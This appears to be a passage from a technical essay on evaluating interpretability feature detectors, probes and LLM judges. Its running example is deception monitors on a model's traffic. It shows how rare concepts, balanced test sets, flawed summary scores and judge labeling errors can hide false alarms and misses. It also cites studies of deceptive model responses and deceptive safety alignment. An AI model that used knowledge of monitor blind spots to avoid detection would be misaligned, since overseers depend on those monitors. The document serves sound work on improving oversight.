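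The specialised autoencoder covered more of the rare physics words than one given the same extra training on general text. Muhamed and colleagues counted a word as covered if it was among the ten output tokens that some feature promotes most strongly. This measure shows whether the autoencoder has a feature related to the word, but not how often that feature fires when the word's meaning is present.

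They also tried a training objective that concentrates on the inputs the autoencoder reconstructs worst. They report that it produces broader features that catch more rare concepts but are less precise. Their best-known result comes from a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. Removing gender-related features raised its accuracy for the worst-served group to 76.0% with a general autoencoder and to 88.5% with a specialised one. The gap almost disappeared when they retrained the classifier afterwards (89.0% against 89.5%). The experiment tests how well features can remove a concept, not how well they detect it. The paper suggests deception as a future use but doesn't test it.

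O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers. These explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in the model's activity on medical text than general autoencoders of the same size. The researchers also found features for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. They compared the autoencoders on reconstruction and on how well a language model could explain the features, but not on recall for a labelled medical concept.

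A mapper can map mangroves with a classifier trained only on coasts. The classifier may find more mangroves there than a general map shows, but its false alarms inland are unknown until someone tests it there. A specialised autoencoder needs the same test on ordinary messages, especially if its training favoured broad features.

### Autoencoder features against plain probes

If the team already has labelled examples of the concept, it could train a probe on the model's activity without an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 labelled datasets. Their feature-based probes combined the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between inputs with and without the concept. The other probes used the model's activity directly.

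Most of the comparisons test how much a practitioner would gain from having feature-based probes as an extra option. On each dataset, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and applies it to the test data. The performance measure is AUC, the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher score than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

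With plenty of balanced data, adding feature-based probes slightly lowered the average result. The researchers had expected features to help more in difficult conditions:

- **Little data.** They trained on as few as 2 examples and as many as 1,024.
- **Class imbalance.** The concept was present in 5% to 95% of the training examples, and the test set had the same proportion.
- **Label noise.** They flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one feature-based probe directly with logistic regression, a standard simple classifier.

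Features gave no meaningful average advantage in any of these conditions. They did better than the alternatives on some datasets, and their success rate rose to 19.6% when the feature-based probes could use every token but the alternatives could use only the last. It fell to 8.7% when the alternatives could also use every token. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single autoencoder feature passed the validation tests for that task.

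Given these results, a plain probe is the stronger starting point for detecting a concept that a team can already label. Features can still be useful because a probe needs labelled examples of a known concept, and a feature may reveal one that nobody was looking for.

The imbalance experiment went no lower than 5%, far above the likely prevalence of most safety-relevant concepts. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on more imbalanced data, with between 1 and 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones. For the five best probes, this raised recall by an average of 9 percentage points over training on equal numbers of both, at a false positive rate of 1%. In a similar experiment on honesty, the gain was 3 points. They tested every probe on equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept, to keep the imbalance in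 training from affecting the scores.

### What a balanced test set does to precision

A balanced test set is suitable for comparing probes, but precision measured on it doesn't apply to a stream in which the concept is rare. For a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the earlier formula for precision gives:

| Share of inputs containing the concept | Where the share comes from | Precision |
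|---|---|---|
| 50% | Test set of Tyagi and Heimersheim | 99% |
| 20% | Lowest share in the probing tasks of Karvonen and colleagues | 96% |
| 5% | Lowest share in the imbalance test of Kantamneni and colleagues | 83% |
| 1% | Invented | 48% |
| 0.1% | Invented | 8% |
| 0.01% | Invented | 0.9% |

At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a million inputs include 1,000 with the concept. The detector flags 900 of them and 9,990 others, so about eleven of every twelve flagged inputs are false positives. Recall and the false positive rate are the same in every row because they don't depend on prevalence. AUC doesn't either, so a detector can have a good AUC even when most of the inputs it flags are false positives.

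At that prevalence, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. A balanced set of 1,000 inputs is too small to show this. Even if none of the 500 inputs without the concept set off an alarm, the false positive rate could be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, and precision would then be only 13%. The team would need about 3,300 inputs without the concept, with no false alarms among them.

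The inputs without the concept also have to resemble the detector's real traffic. Researchers often choose inputs that contrast with the positive examples, such as honest answers to the same questions that produced the lies. Real traffic also contains code, recipes and novels about liars, and may trigger more or fewer false alarms. A team with access to that traffic can instead estimate precision from a random sample of flagged messages, as in the earlier examples.

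### Why recall on chosen examples may not carry over

Prevalence has no direct effect on recall, but recall does depend on which kinds of positive example the test set contains, so a figure measured on a balanced test set may not carry over to real use. Suppose a deception detector catches 95% of outright lies and 30% of misleading omissions. If nine tenths of the deceptive test examples are outright lies, its measured recall is about 89%. If omissions make up 60% of the deception in real use, its recall there is 56%.

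Kantamneni and colleagues found an extreme case of this. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Tests in English alone would not have revealed this failure.

The way people build test sets tends to make the examples easier to detect than natural ones. A person or a language model asked to write an example of deception will probably write an obvious one, because an ambiguous example would look like a failure to follow the instructions. People who want to deceive try not to be obvious. Examples written for a test set are also often short and about one thing, whereas a real deceptive statement may be a single sentence in a long and otherwise honest conversation.

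Filtering the test inputs can also make recall look higher than it would be in use. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the spam emails that the model recognised as spam when asked. This was reasonable, because a probe can't be expected to find a concept the model doesn't represent. But their recall figures therefore apply only to emails the model recognises. A spam filter in use would also receive the other spam emails, and would probably miss more of them.

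Their experiment with generated training data shows how artificial examples can differ from real ones. They had a language model write extra spam emails based on 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positive examples with generated emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, apparently because the probes were learning the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to one another. A test set made the same way would repeat a few patterns, and a detector could get high recall on it by recognising those patterns.

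Chosen examples can also be harder than natural ones. Tian and colleagues' passages sometimes gave a feature too little context, and a team can deliberately write subtle lies or requests in many languages. The bias can therefore be in either direction, and it is hard to tell which without some natural examples for comparison.

In the earlier example of a million transcripts, labellers estimated that the flagged group contained 1,600 deceptive transcripts. If the detector's recall is 90% on a curated test set and the same on the real transcripts, it missed about 178 deceptive transcripts. If its recall on the real transcripts is only 60%, it missed about 1,070. Labellers could not tell which is the case by checking the flagged transcripts, because these would look the same either way.

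## Tests of the summary scores themselves

Most studies of features report one number per feature, such as an F1 score or a correlation. A badly chosen score can hide false alarms or misses even when the sample is sound. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such scores, including all those they found in 19 earlier studies, by corrupting the labels and checking whether each score fell. Land-cover mappers have argued for decades over their own summary score, kappa.

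### Removing and adding labels

Each test starts with a unit, such as a neuron or a probe, and the concept that describes it correctly. Every input has a label for whether the concept is present. The test then has three steps:

1. Compute the score from the unit's activations and the correct labels.
2. Change the labels at random. In the missing-labels test, each positive label has an even chance of becoming negative. In the extra-labels test, enough negative labels become positive to double the number of positives.
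3. Compute the score again and check whether it has fallen by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of units in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues used real units from vision and language models in eight settings. They also simulated units that match their concept perfectly and fire on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

The altered labels imitate descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats, or "animal" for one that fires only on dogs. They correspond to a detector's two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Suppose a feature fires on exactly the inputs that contain the concept. Removing half the labels turns half its firings into false alarms, so precision drops to 50% while recall stays at 100%. Doubling the labels makes the feature miss half the cases, so recall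 drops to 50% while precision stays at 100%. A score that doesn't fall in the extra-labels test therefore doesn't measure misses.

Real categories are not random sets of inputs, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier, using broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Every score stayed on the same side of the 90% threshold, although some of the failing scores did noticeably better.

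### Which scores pass

Five scores passed, eleven failed at least one test, and the results for the other two were inconclusive. The five are:

- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).
- IoU, or intersection over union, which equals hits / (hits + false alarms + misses). It always ranks detectors in the same order as F1.
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves.
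- Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the activations and the labels rise and fall together.
- Cosine similarity, which is the same calculation without first subtracting the average from each list.

The table gives the results for real units. Precision and recall treat the detector's firings as predictions of the concept. AUC and AUPRC each appear twice because Oikarinen and colleagues tested them in both directions, using the labels to predict the firings and the activations to predict the concept.

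| Score | Units for which it fell, missing labels | Units for which it fell, extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision alone | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Recall alone | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, labels predict firing | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, activations predict concept | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC, labels predict firing | 95.6% | 99.5% |
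| AUPRC, activations predict concept | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |

AUC fails in both directions. The first version dropped for only 59% of units when the extra labels created misses, and the second, which is the usual AUC of a detector, dropped for only 53% when the missing labels created false alarms.

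The version of AUPRC that suits a detector is one of the two scores with inconclusive test results. It passed on real units but was unreliable for simulated units that fire on about half of the inputs, which does not rule out using it for rare concepts.

The two rows for correlation show that a good formula also needs a suitable sample. With a uniform random sample, correlation fell for nearly every unit in the extra-labels test. When half of the sample came from the unit's strongest activations, it fell for only 60% of units.

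### Why rarity explains most failures

A simulated unit fires on exactly the inputs that contain the concept, which make up a share *γ* of all inputs. Doubling the number of inputs labeled as containing the concept lowers the unit's accuracy by *γ*. If *γ* is 1 in 10,000, accuracy falls by only 0.0001, even though the unit now misses half of the labeled inputs. F1 falls by a third and IoU by half, however rare the concept is, because neither formula includes the inputs on which the unit is correctly inactive. When the concept is rare, correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71 in both tests.

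The detector's AUC has the same weakness as accuracy, but for false alarms. Removing half of the labels lowers it by *γ* / (4 − 2*γ*), where *γ* is the fraction of inputs on which the unit fires. The drop is 0.026 for a unit that fires on a tenth of the inputs and 0.00025 for one that fires on a thousandth. Half of the alarms are false in both cases, but AUC measures false alarms as a share of the many inputs that don't contain the concept.

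By definition, precision leaves out misses and recall leaves out false alarms, so each fails one of the tests at any prevalence.

Top-and-random sampling fails because the sample contains too few random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 of them, and the score can fall only if at least one carries an added label. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − *γ*)²⁵, which is 93% for a unit that fires on a tenth of the inputs, 22% for one in 100 and 2.5% for one in 1,000. In the simulations, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of runs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that weighting the sample correctly would fix this, but weights can't help when the sample contains no misses, as in the earlier example of a rare concept.

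Test sets with generated examples have a related problem. Researchers often count the generated inputs as positives and everything in an ordinary dataset as negatives, so the ordinary inputs that also contain the concept lack positive labels. These studies have mostly used scores, such as the detector's AUC, that barely change when labels are missing and are therefore poor at revealing false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues propose estimating precision from people's ratings of the inputs that make the detector fire, estimating recall from the generated inputs, and combining the two into F1. Recall would still depend on how closely the generated inputs resemble real ones.

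### Units whose function is known

Passing both label tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues added a test on units whose function they already knew. Most were neurons in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron represents one class by design. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones. This measure is itself an AUPRC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and near 0 for random guessing.

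Correlation had the highest average, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Precision alone averaged 0.67, and correlation on a top-and-random sample averaged 0.66. Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the activations, averaged only 0.09, because it depends largely on the many inputs where the concept is absent and the detector does not fire.

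Recall alone reached 0.80, almost the same as F1, although it fails the missing-labels test. The second test therefore gives little reason to prefer F1 to recall. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from the hidden units that researchers usually want to explain. They think correlation beats F1 because F1 requires a threshold, which discards information about how strongly a unit fires. A detector with a fixed threshold, such as an alarm, discards that information too, so correlation's lead may not help in judging one.

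Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither of the label tests reveals. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier, cosine similarity's result in the known-function test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores didn't change. The added constant has no functional importance because the next layer can cancel it. The researchers therefore recommend correlation instead.

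### The mappers' dispute over kappa

The mappers' dispute also began with rare classes. Overall accuracy is 98% both for the invented map that finds three quarters of the forest loss and for a map that shows no loss at all. In the early 1980s, remote-sensing researchers adopted the kappa coefficient as an improvement, according to Foody, in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*. Kappa measures how far the agreement between map and reference exceeds what chance would produce:

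*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is overall accuracy, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if the classes were placed at random in both the map and the reference, without changing the class shares in either. The invented map shows loss on 3% of pixels and the true figure is 2%, so *pₑ* = 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951 and *κ* = 0.59. The map with no loss has a kappa of zero, so in this example kappa works as its supporters intended.

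Olofsson and colleagues nevertheless strongly discourage its use, and give three objections:

- Kappa doesn't describe the accuracy that a user of the map would encounter. It is lower than the probability that a randomly chosen pixel is correct.
- The correction for chance rests on an unreasonable assumption. It uses the map's own class shares to define chance, and these shares are not random.
- Kappa is highly correlated with overall accuracy, so it adds nothing to it.

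The redundancy objection is weak for rare classes, because the two maps above have the same overall accuracy but very different kappas. The objection holds for maps with the same class shares, because *pₑ* is then fixed and kappa is just overall accuracy rescaled. Foody makes almost the opposite complaint, that a map with an overall accuracy of 95% can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900.

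Some of that range reflects real differences in quality, since the map with the lowest value never places the rare class correctly. But prevalence alone can account for much of it. A map that finds 95% of a class with a false positive rate of 5% has a kappa of 0.90 if the class covers half of the region and 0.26 if it covers 1%.

Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, recommend dropping the whole family of kappa indices, including some that Pontius himself had devised. They replace it with two components of error. With two classes, these are:

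quantity disagreement = difference between false alarms and misses / all units

allocation disagreement = 2 × the smaller of false alarms and misses / all units.

The invented map has 150 false alarms and 50 misses among 10,000 pixels. It shows 100 pixels of loss too many, so the quantity component is 1%. It also puts 50 pixels of loss in the wrong place, and each of these produces one miss and one false alarm, so the allocation component is also 1%. The two add up to the total error of 2%. Someone who only wants to know how much forest disappeared needs the quantity component, while someone who sends inspectors to the clearings also needs the allocation component.

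For feature detectors, quantity disagreement compares the firing rate with prevalence, two numbers that are easy to confuse. But quantity and allocation disagreement are both shares of the whole population, so they are tiny for a rare concept. If a concept appears in one message in 10,000, a detector that never fires has a quantity disagreement of 0.01% and an allocation disagreement of zero. User's and producer's accuracy make its failure much easier to see.

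Kappa is still used despite these criticisms. *Death to Kappa* recommended dropping it and reporting disagreement components instead. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, examined 200 articles that cite that paper. A quarter did both, a quarter only dropped kappa, a quarter only added the disagreement components, and a quarter did neither. In his slides *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, Pontius quotes one article that cites *Death to Kappa* as evidence that kappa is excellent.

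For a rare concept, F1 gives interpretability researchers almost the same score as kappa, because the two formulas converge as the correctly ignored inputs increasingly outnumber the rest. For the invented map, F1 is 0.60 and kappa is 0.59. F1 doesn't correct for chance, so that objection doesn't apply to it. But like kappa, it doesn't describe what a user encounters, because a user who receives an alarm can't tell from F1 how likely the alarm is to be right.

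### One detector at four prevalences

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, and varied prevalence from 1% to 99%. With perfect labels, precision was 80% when half the cases were positive but only 31% when a tenth were.

Foody was mainly interested in the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which some researchers promote as a standard score for every field:

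MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(flagged × unflagged × with concept × without concept).

Correct rejections are the unflagged inputs without the concept, and every term is a count. For yes-or-no data, MCC is the same as Pearson correlation, so correlating a thresholded feature with the labels gives the MCC. Its supporters argue that it is high only when all four cells of the error matrix are good, but Foody shows that this depends on correct labels. A classifier no better than a coin toss reached an MCC of up to 0.65 when 30% of the reference labels were wrong and the classifier made the same mistakes.

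MCC also changes with prevalence when the labels are perfect, as do F1 and kappa. The table gives all three for the earlier detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| Prevalence | F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

A change in F1 from 0.94 to 0.15 is larger than most differences between competing detectors, so comparing F1 scores from different samples can put the wrong one first. Suppose a second detector has a recall of only 70% and a false positive rate of 5%. It is worse on both counts, but its developers test it on a balanced set:

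| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on a balanced set | F1 at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90% | 1% | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Second detector | 70% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.21 |

A worse detector can appear better if it is tested on a balanced set. For example, one team might report an F1 of 0.62 on realistic traffic while another reports 0.80 for a worse detector on a balanced set. Even a detector that flags every input has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set, which is higher than the first team's score.

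There is evidence of a similar effect in published map studies. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, combined the overall accuracies from 20 studies that classified remote-sensing data. The share of the largest class explained 61% of the differences in accuracy between studies. None of the other 13 characteristics they examined, such as the number of classes or the type of device, improved the prediction. Ranking those studies by overall accuracy would therefore largely rank them by the share of their largest class. Klingwort and colleagues ask authors to publish the whole error matrix so that readers can calculate whichever score they need.

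### Ranking many features and judging one

A single score is useful for choosing among many features. A team that wants a deception detector might have thousands of candidates, and precision and recall often rank them differently. Precision alone would favour features that fire on one narrow form of deception, while recall alone would favour features that fire on almost everything. F1 or correlation gives one ranking that reflects both kinds of error. The comparison is fair if the team scores every candidate on the same labelled sample, because prevalence is then the same. It is less fair between features for different concepts, since a high F1 is easier to reach for a common concept.

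Once the team has chosen a feature, the single score leaves out what it needs to know. Consider two detectors on the service that handles ten million messages a day, 10,000 of them deceptive:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Messages flagged | Deceptive messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 50% | 75% | 0.60 | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Detector B | 75% | 50% | 0.60 | 6,667 | 5,000 |

If the reviewers can read only 7,000 messages a day, the team needs detector B. If each missed message could do serious harm, the team has reason to hire more reviewers and use detector A. F1 is the same for both detectors, so it can't help the team choose between them. For similar reasons, Pontius rejects any universal rule for choosing a metric or deciding what value is acceptable. He calls the old recommendation that maps should be more than 85% correct "absurd" because it isn't tied to a particular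 question.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that precision and recall each fail one of the label tests. They fail different tests, so reporting both numbers solves the problem.

Reporting precision and recall separately also shows which one is more uncertain. In the million-transcript example, the team knew precision to within about 6 points, but recall could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. With precision at 80%, that puts F1 between 0.51 and 0.88. A reader given only the F1 range couldn't tell that nearly all of the uncertainty is about recall.

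## Evidence on errors in the reference labels

User's and producer's accuracy are both calculated as if the reference labels were correct. But the people and language models that supply these labels make mistakes, and when a class is rare, even a low error rate can completely change the result. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the sampled units can still be mislabeled.

### How mappers get reference labels

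Field visits give the most trusted labels but are expensive in remote forest, so trained interpreters usually label the sampled pixels from aerial photographs or from satellite images sharper than those used for the map. *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data* (Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert, 2019) describes three ways to do this. The interpreter can give the whole pixel one label, label a set of points inside it, or divide it into parts and estimate what covers each one. In the second and third methods, a fixed rule then turns the results into a single class for the pixel.

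Radoux and colleagues put the typical accuracy of interpreters' reference labels at 80%, with individual interpreters ranging from 11% to 100%. Errors arise when interpreters lose concentration, misread images, or label too few points to judge a pixel that contains several kinds of land cover.

*The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators* (McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues, 2018) lists earlier findings on errors in reference data. Twelve professionals who identified groups of tree species in Norwegian forests agreed with field data 31% to 79% of the time. In a Canadian study, 30% of labels for conifer, deciduous and mixed stands were wrong. Five trained interpreters of video from the Brazilian Amazon disagreed almost 30% of the time.

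*Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (Foody, 2024) reports an average agreement of 86% for the same Amazon study, so the two figures probably measure disagreement differently. Agreement was 92% for primary forest but only 49% for forest regrowing after clearance. Foody adds that experts can agree on a wrong label, which makes accuracy lower than agreement suggests.

### Interpreters against field crews in Minnesota

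McRoberts and colleagues measured how such errors affect an estimate. In a Minnesota county, field crews had recorded whether each of about 300 plots was forest. For each of two maps, they sampled 75 plots mapped as forest and 75 mapped as non-forest. Three experienced interpreters labelled each plot from aerial images without seeing the crews' records or each other's answers, and the majority label became the reference.

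The estimated share of forest was nearly the same with either set of labels. For one map, it was 73.8% with the interpreters' labels and 72.3% with the crews'. However, the usual formula greatly understated the uncertainty. It gave a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, but including the interpreters' errors raised this to about 3.7, or 2.3 times as large. The standard error increased by a factor of about 1.7 for the other map and 1.4 in simulations.

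The simulations also showed that interpreters' errors can bias the estimate itself. In one simulation, forest covered 82% of the land and each interpreter was right 75% of the time. A single interpreter gave an estimate of 66%. A majority vote of seven raised it to 77.5% if their errors were independent, but only to 67.5% if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. The researchers expect high correlations in practice, because the interpreters look at the same image and find the same places difficult. They recommend at least three interpreters, and five or seven when one class covers most of the map.

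### A perfect detector with an apparent recall of 9%

In studies of feature detectors, the reference labels often come from a language model, called a judge, instead of a human interpreter. Two rates describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share it labels correctly among inputs that contain the concept. Specificity is the share it labels correctly among inputs that don't, which equals one minus its false positive rate.

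Consider an invented judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It labels a million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are deceptive. A perfect detector flags exactly those 1,000:

| | Judge: deceptive | Judge: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| **Silent** | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The judge's labels give a prevalence of 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. Scored against these labels, the detector appears to have missed 9,990 deceptive messages, giving it a recall of 950/10,940, or about 9%. Its apparent precision is still 95%. The low apparent recall is almost entirely due to the judge's imperfect specificity, because it would still be only 9% if the judge's sensitivity were 100%.

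Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same effect for radiology, where language models extract diagnoses from written reports. When disease prevalence was 10% and the language model had perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to have a sensitivity of 53%. For rare findings, they advise writing the language model's instructions to maximise specificity.

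Errors in the reference labels also distort accuracy estimates for maps. Foody simulated a map that labels 85% of each class correctly and checked it against imperfect references whose errors were independent of the map's. For a very rare class, measured producer's accuracy fell from 85% to 15%, because nearly every pixel that the reference assigned to the class was a mistake, and the map assigned the class to only 15% of those pixels, which is its false positive rate. With a reference that was 86% accurate, a class covering 1% of the land appeared to cover 14.7%. In Foody's earlier simulations of change on 1% of the land or less, reference errors inflated the estimated area of change by up to two orders of magnitude.

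### Correcting for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists correct prevalence estimates for known test errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Write *π* for true prevalence, *m* for the share of inputs the judge labels positive, *t* for its sensitivity and *c* for its specificity. The positive labels consist of correct ones and false ones:

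*m* = *tπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*) = (*t* + *c* − 1)*π* + (1 − *c*).

Solving for *π* gives the estimator:

*π* = (*m* − (1 − *c*)) / (*t* + *c* − 1).

The numerator is the rate of positives the judge reports minus the rate it would report if no input contained the concept. In the example, the formula gives (0.01094 − 0.01)/0.94 = 0.001, the true prevalence. Applying the same correction separately to the flagged and silent messages gives 1,000 deceptive messages among the flagged ones and none among the silent ones, so the detector's corrected recall is 100%.

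These results depend on knowing that specificity is exactly 99%. The next table keeps the judge's labels the same and changes only the specificity that the team assumes:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence | Estimated recall of the perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.43% | impossible |
| 98.9% | −0.01% | impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.10% | 100% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% | 49% |
| 99.5% | 0.63% | 16% |

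An error of a tenth of a point in specificity halves the estimated recall or makes the estimated prevalence negative. If the team tests the judge on 1,000 messages known to be free of deception and finds ten false positives, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 98.2% to 99.5%, wider than the range in the table. To reduce the standard error of prevalence to 0.02 points, a fifth of the true value, the team would need about 280,000 deception-free messages. Perfect human labels on 280,000 random messages would give a standard error of only 0.006 points without the judge. When the human labels come from a random sample, this correction gives a more precise estimate than those labels alone only if the judge's false positive rate is lower than the prevalence. For rarer concepts, the judge is more useful for choosing which messages people read, as in the earlier example of a model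 used as a second detector.

Medical surveys show the same instability. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the HIV prevalence in a survey of pregnant women in East Africa from 5.3% to 2.4%. The corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 points, largely because the estimate of specificity came from only 32 women known not to have HIV. A 2020 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, measured a Covid-19 prevalence of 1.5% with a test whose false positive rate was estimated at 0.5%, based on two false positives. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) concludes that the data alone could not rule out a prevalence of zero. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that researchers often apply the correction as if they knew the test's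 accuracy exactly.

### Corrected results for language-model judges

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the correction to language-model judges. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which they measure on a calibration set labelled by people. They also show how to divide that set between inputs with and without the concept. By their variance formula, the calibration set for the invented judge should contain about 450 inputs without deception for every deceptive one.

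*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the correction to measure how often 17 language models endorse authoritarian statements. Its intervals include uncertainty from both the models' responses and the human-labelled calibration data, because both were resampled. When models answered survey questions in free text, the corrected rate was 16.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 (interval 7% to 36%) and 52% for EuroLLM (interval 33% to 100%). These intervals are wide even though the behaviour is far more common than deception is likely to be.

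A judge's error rates can also depend on the material it judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. On biology questions, one judge's *J* was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. Using a single calibration for both models could make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and checking that the values are similar before using one calibration for them all. Even a high *J* isn't enough for rare concepts, as the invented judge has a *J* of 0.94 and its corrected estimates are still unstable.

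### How accurate judges are on safety concepts

Recent studies report specificities well below 99%, usually from small samples:

- *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell if a model's written reasoning showed awareness of safety. On 100 outputs, it agreed with the majority of three people in 93 cases, with four false positives and three misses. Specificity was therefore 39/43, or 91%, with a confidence interval from about 78% to 97%.
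- *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge of unsafe responses with people's labels on 500 samples. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because they mentioned a dangerous topic.
- *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) checked a judge of deception against the majority human label. It agreed on 88.9% of the deceptive responses and 88.6% of the others, after the removal of responses that people had marked "Unclear".

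The next table shows what would happen if these judges had the same error rates on traffic in which 0.1% of messages contained the concept:

| Concept judged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence the judge would report | Apparent recall of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 99% | 1.1% | 8.7% |
| Safety awareness in reasoning | 95% | 91% | 9.4% | 1.0% |
| Unsafe response | 98% | 86% | 13.8% | 0.7% |
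| Deceptive response | 89% | 89% | 11.5% | 0.8% |

These studies used responses to test prompts, many of which involved harmful requests. Judges would probably produce fewer false positives on ordinary code and recipes, so the last two columns illustrate the risk and don't predict results on a real service. But for a perfect detector's apparent recall to reach 90% at this prevalence, a judge would need a specificity of about 99.99%, which samples of a few hundred can't establish.

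The accuracy of LLM judges also depends on the concept and the setting. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognise violence better than unsafe financial advice. A judge's accuracy on one harm is therefore weak evidence about its accuracy on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' labels with 6,442 human-verified labels from tests in which attackers try to make a model misbehave. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

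### When the detector and the judge make the same mistakes

In the 9% example, the judge's errors are independent of the detector's. Independent errors usually make a detector look worse than it is, but they can inflate its precision when its true precision is low. With the invented judge, any detector with a true precision below about 17% appears slightly more precise than it is.

Shared errors have the opposite effect. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are deceptive, half of them outright lies and half misleading omissions. A detector flags all 500 lies, misses all 500 omissions, and wrongly flags 500 stories about liars. The table compares its scores under three sets of labels. Both judges also miss 500 deceptive messages and wrongly label 500 others as deceptive:

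| Source of the labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 50% | 50% |
| Judge whose errors are independent of the detector's | 25% | 25% |
| Judge that makes exactly the detector's errors | 100% | 100% |

The two judges are equally accurate, so a standard accuracy test would not distinguish them. Suppose the team uses the judge that shares the detector's errors and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for flagged and silent messages. It would estimate that about 200% of the flagged messages are deceptive. Because this figure is impossible, the team would know there was a problem, but it still would not know the detector's true accuracy. If the judge shared only some of the detector's errors, the corrected figures could look plausible and still be too high. To avoid this, the team would have to measure the judge's error rates separately for flagged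 and silent messages.

Both effects also appear in map simulations, but they are smaller. *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* (Foody, 2010) examined scenarios in which a 10% error in the reference lowered producer's accuracy by 18.5% when the errors were independent and raised it by 12.3% when they were correlated. Correlated errors are likely when interpreters and the map's classifier rely on similar images.

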